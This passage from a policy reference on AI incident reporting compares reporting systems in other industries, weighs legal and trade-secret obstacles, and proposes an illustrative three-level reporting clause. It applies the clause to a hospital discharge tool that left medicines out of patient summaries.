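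Ortega also does not specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. If 10 of 1,000 such requests get through, the result matches the claim. If 25 get through, the claim is almost certainly false, because a filter that good would let 25 or more through in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. But even a single request getting through is five times as likely with a 95% filter as with a 99% one, so it technically weakens the claim a little. Without a standard, one developer could report every such request while another reports none. Developers could avoid this by stating in advance which results would contradict each claim.

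The proposal covers only publicly released systems and extreme threats, so it might have missed the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test, and it would not cover the discharge tool. Ortega says developers could in principle write cases for internal use too, and the method would also work for ordinary harms. For example, the discharge tool's developer could claim that pharmacists catch at least 95% of dangerous omissions, and report any hospital where they catch far fewer.

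### What nine industries suggest about who should receive reports

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals often need different rules. For example, people report their mistakes more readily if they don't expect a fine, but a regulator that never issues fines has little power over careless companies.

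The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, removes the names of people who report and, with some exceptions, keeps the regulator from using the reports to punish them. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. The United States rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

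AI seems closer to rail than to aviation. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Most of their staff don't belong to unions, which help run one of aviation's voluntary programmes. A voluntary system could still collect near misses that no law covers, but regulators shouldn't rely on it for serious failures.

Mandatory reporting has worked better for serious events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because they are required to. They also cite a study in which identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because companies became more careful.

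Information about a failure may also be spread among many people, as with the discharge tool. Poison control centres, doctors, farm workers and several government agencies all report or share data on pesticides. But every extra channel costs money to run, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it critical to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. Having too many separate systems also makes the data harder to combine. In cybersecurity, 22 United States agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

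### Why companies hold back, and what might help

A law that stops lawyers from obtaining AI incident reports for court cases could ease the fear of lawsuits. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if their reports had this protection. But it would disadvantage injured people, who may have no other way to learn what happened. A reasonable compromise would protect the company's analysis but not the underlying logs, and would require companies to keep those logs so that they can't avoid lawsuits by deleting them.

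Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation can also protect a company. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that it can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. United States courts can find a company negligent for skipping a reasonable precaution, even if its competitors skip it too. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. An AI developer that never checks for harm could face the same argument. The chance to reduce liability gives careful companies a reason to document their work, but it won't persuade a company whose records would show carelessness.

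Companies may also leave out details to protect trade secrets, as OpenAI did when it didn't disclose how much training its faulty graders affected. The developer could send the regulator a full report and publish a shorter one, with a note from an outside reviewer on whether the missing details would change the conclusion. The regulator should decide which details stay secret, because companies can claim secrecy for too much. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects from the public.

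Some details would help attackers, such as the exact wording that defeats a developer's safety filter. Software companies often delay publishing details of a flaw until customers have installed the fix, and AI developers could do the same. However, Wei and Heim point out that developers may not be able to fix an AI safety problem in the model itself as easily as they patch a security flaw. A delay that lasts until the problem is fixed could therefore continue indefinitely. A set review date would help, and customers should get a confidential warning in the meantime.

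The last problem is weak enforcement. In 2000, the NRC said it would rate reporting violations by how much they interfered with its oversight. Failing to submit a written licensee event report was an example of a Level IV violation, the least serious level. Failing to notify the agency by telephone could be Level III if it substantially affected the agency's response. AI regulators could scale fines in the same way. But they can't fine a company for hiding a failure they never hear about, so they would also need to inspect a random sample of the failures that companies decided not to report.

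A company can follow the reporting procedure without properly looking for harm. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Inspectors should therefore ask both whether the company filled in every section and whether it looked where it was most likely to find harm.

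### A model clause

The following clause is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any existing law.

1. This clause applies when a developer corrects, restricts or withdraws an AI system because of a failure, or states that a failure had no significant effect.
2. The developer must record the harm it looked for, the records it searched, the smallest effect it could have found, and which safeguards worked. It must keep this record and the affected version for five years.
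3. The developer must assess what the failure would do in each kind of setting where customers use the system or the developer offers it, including settings without the safeguard that prevented harm. It must list earlier failures with the same cause in any version or product.
4. If the developer does not know the effect, it must say so and give a date for its next update.
5. The developer's other duties depend on the level of the failure:

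| Level | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious injury is not credible in any of the settings assessed | Keep the record for inspection |
| 2 | Serious injury is credible in at least one setting | Send the record to the regulator within 60 days |
| 3 | The failure contributed to a death, or the developer cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that it seriously injured more than 100 people | Notify the regulator within 24 hours, send the record within 60 days, and let an investigator chosen by the regulator repeat the assessment |

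Level 3 depends on what the developer can rule out, so a developer that barely looks for harm faces more scrutiny, whereas under many existing laws it would face less. The figure of 100 is a placeholder. Legislators should choose the number because, as Guerra and Khlaaf explain, an acceptable level of risk depends on public values as well as science. The clause covers only physical injury, and a full law would need similar levels for harms such as discrimination. The clause is weakest at Level 1, where nobody outside the company sees the record unless an inspector asks for it.

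For the discharge tool, the clause would apply on the day the developer withdrew the update. The developer could not yet rule out serious injury to more than 100 of the 200,000 patients, so it would have to notify the regulator within 24 hours and say that it did not yet know the effect. From its review of 3,000 summaries, the developer would know that no more than about 333 patients had missed an important medicine, but not how many of them came to serious harm. The failure would therefore stay at Level 3, and an outside investigator would repeat the assessment. The developer would also have to record that about 2 patients in every 1,000 would miss an important medicine in a hospital with no pharmacist check, and list any earlier version that had left medicines out. If the developer spent about 1,170 hours checking 7,000 more summaries and again found no cases, the upper bound would fall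 to about 100 patients. If it also knew of no deaths, the failure would drop to Level 2 and the developer would no longer need an outside investigator.
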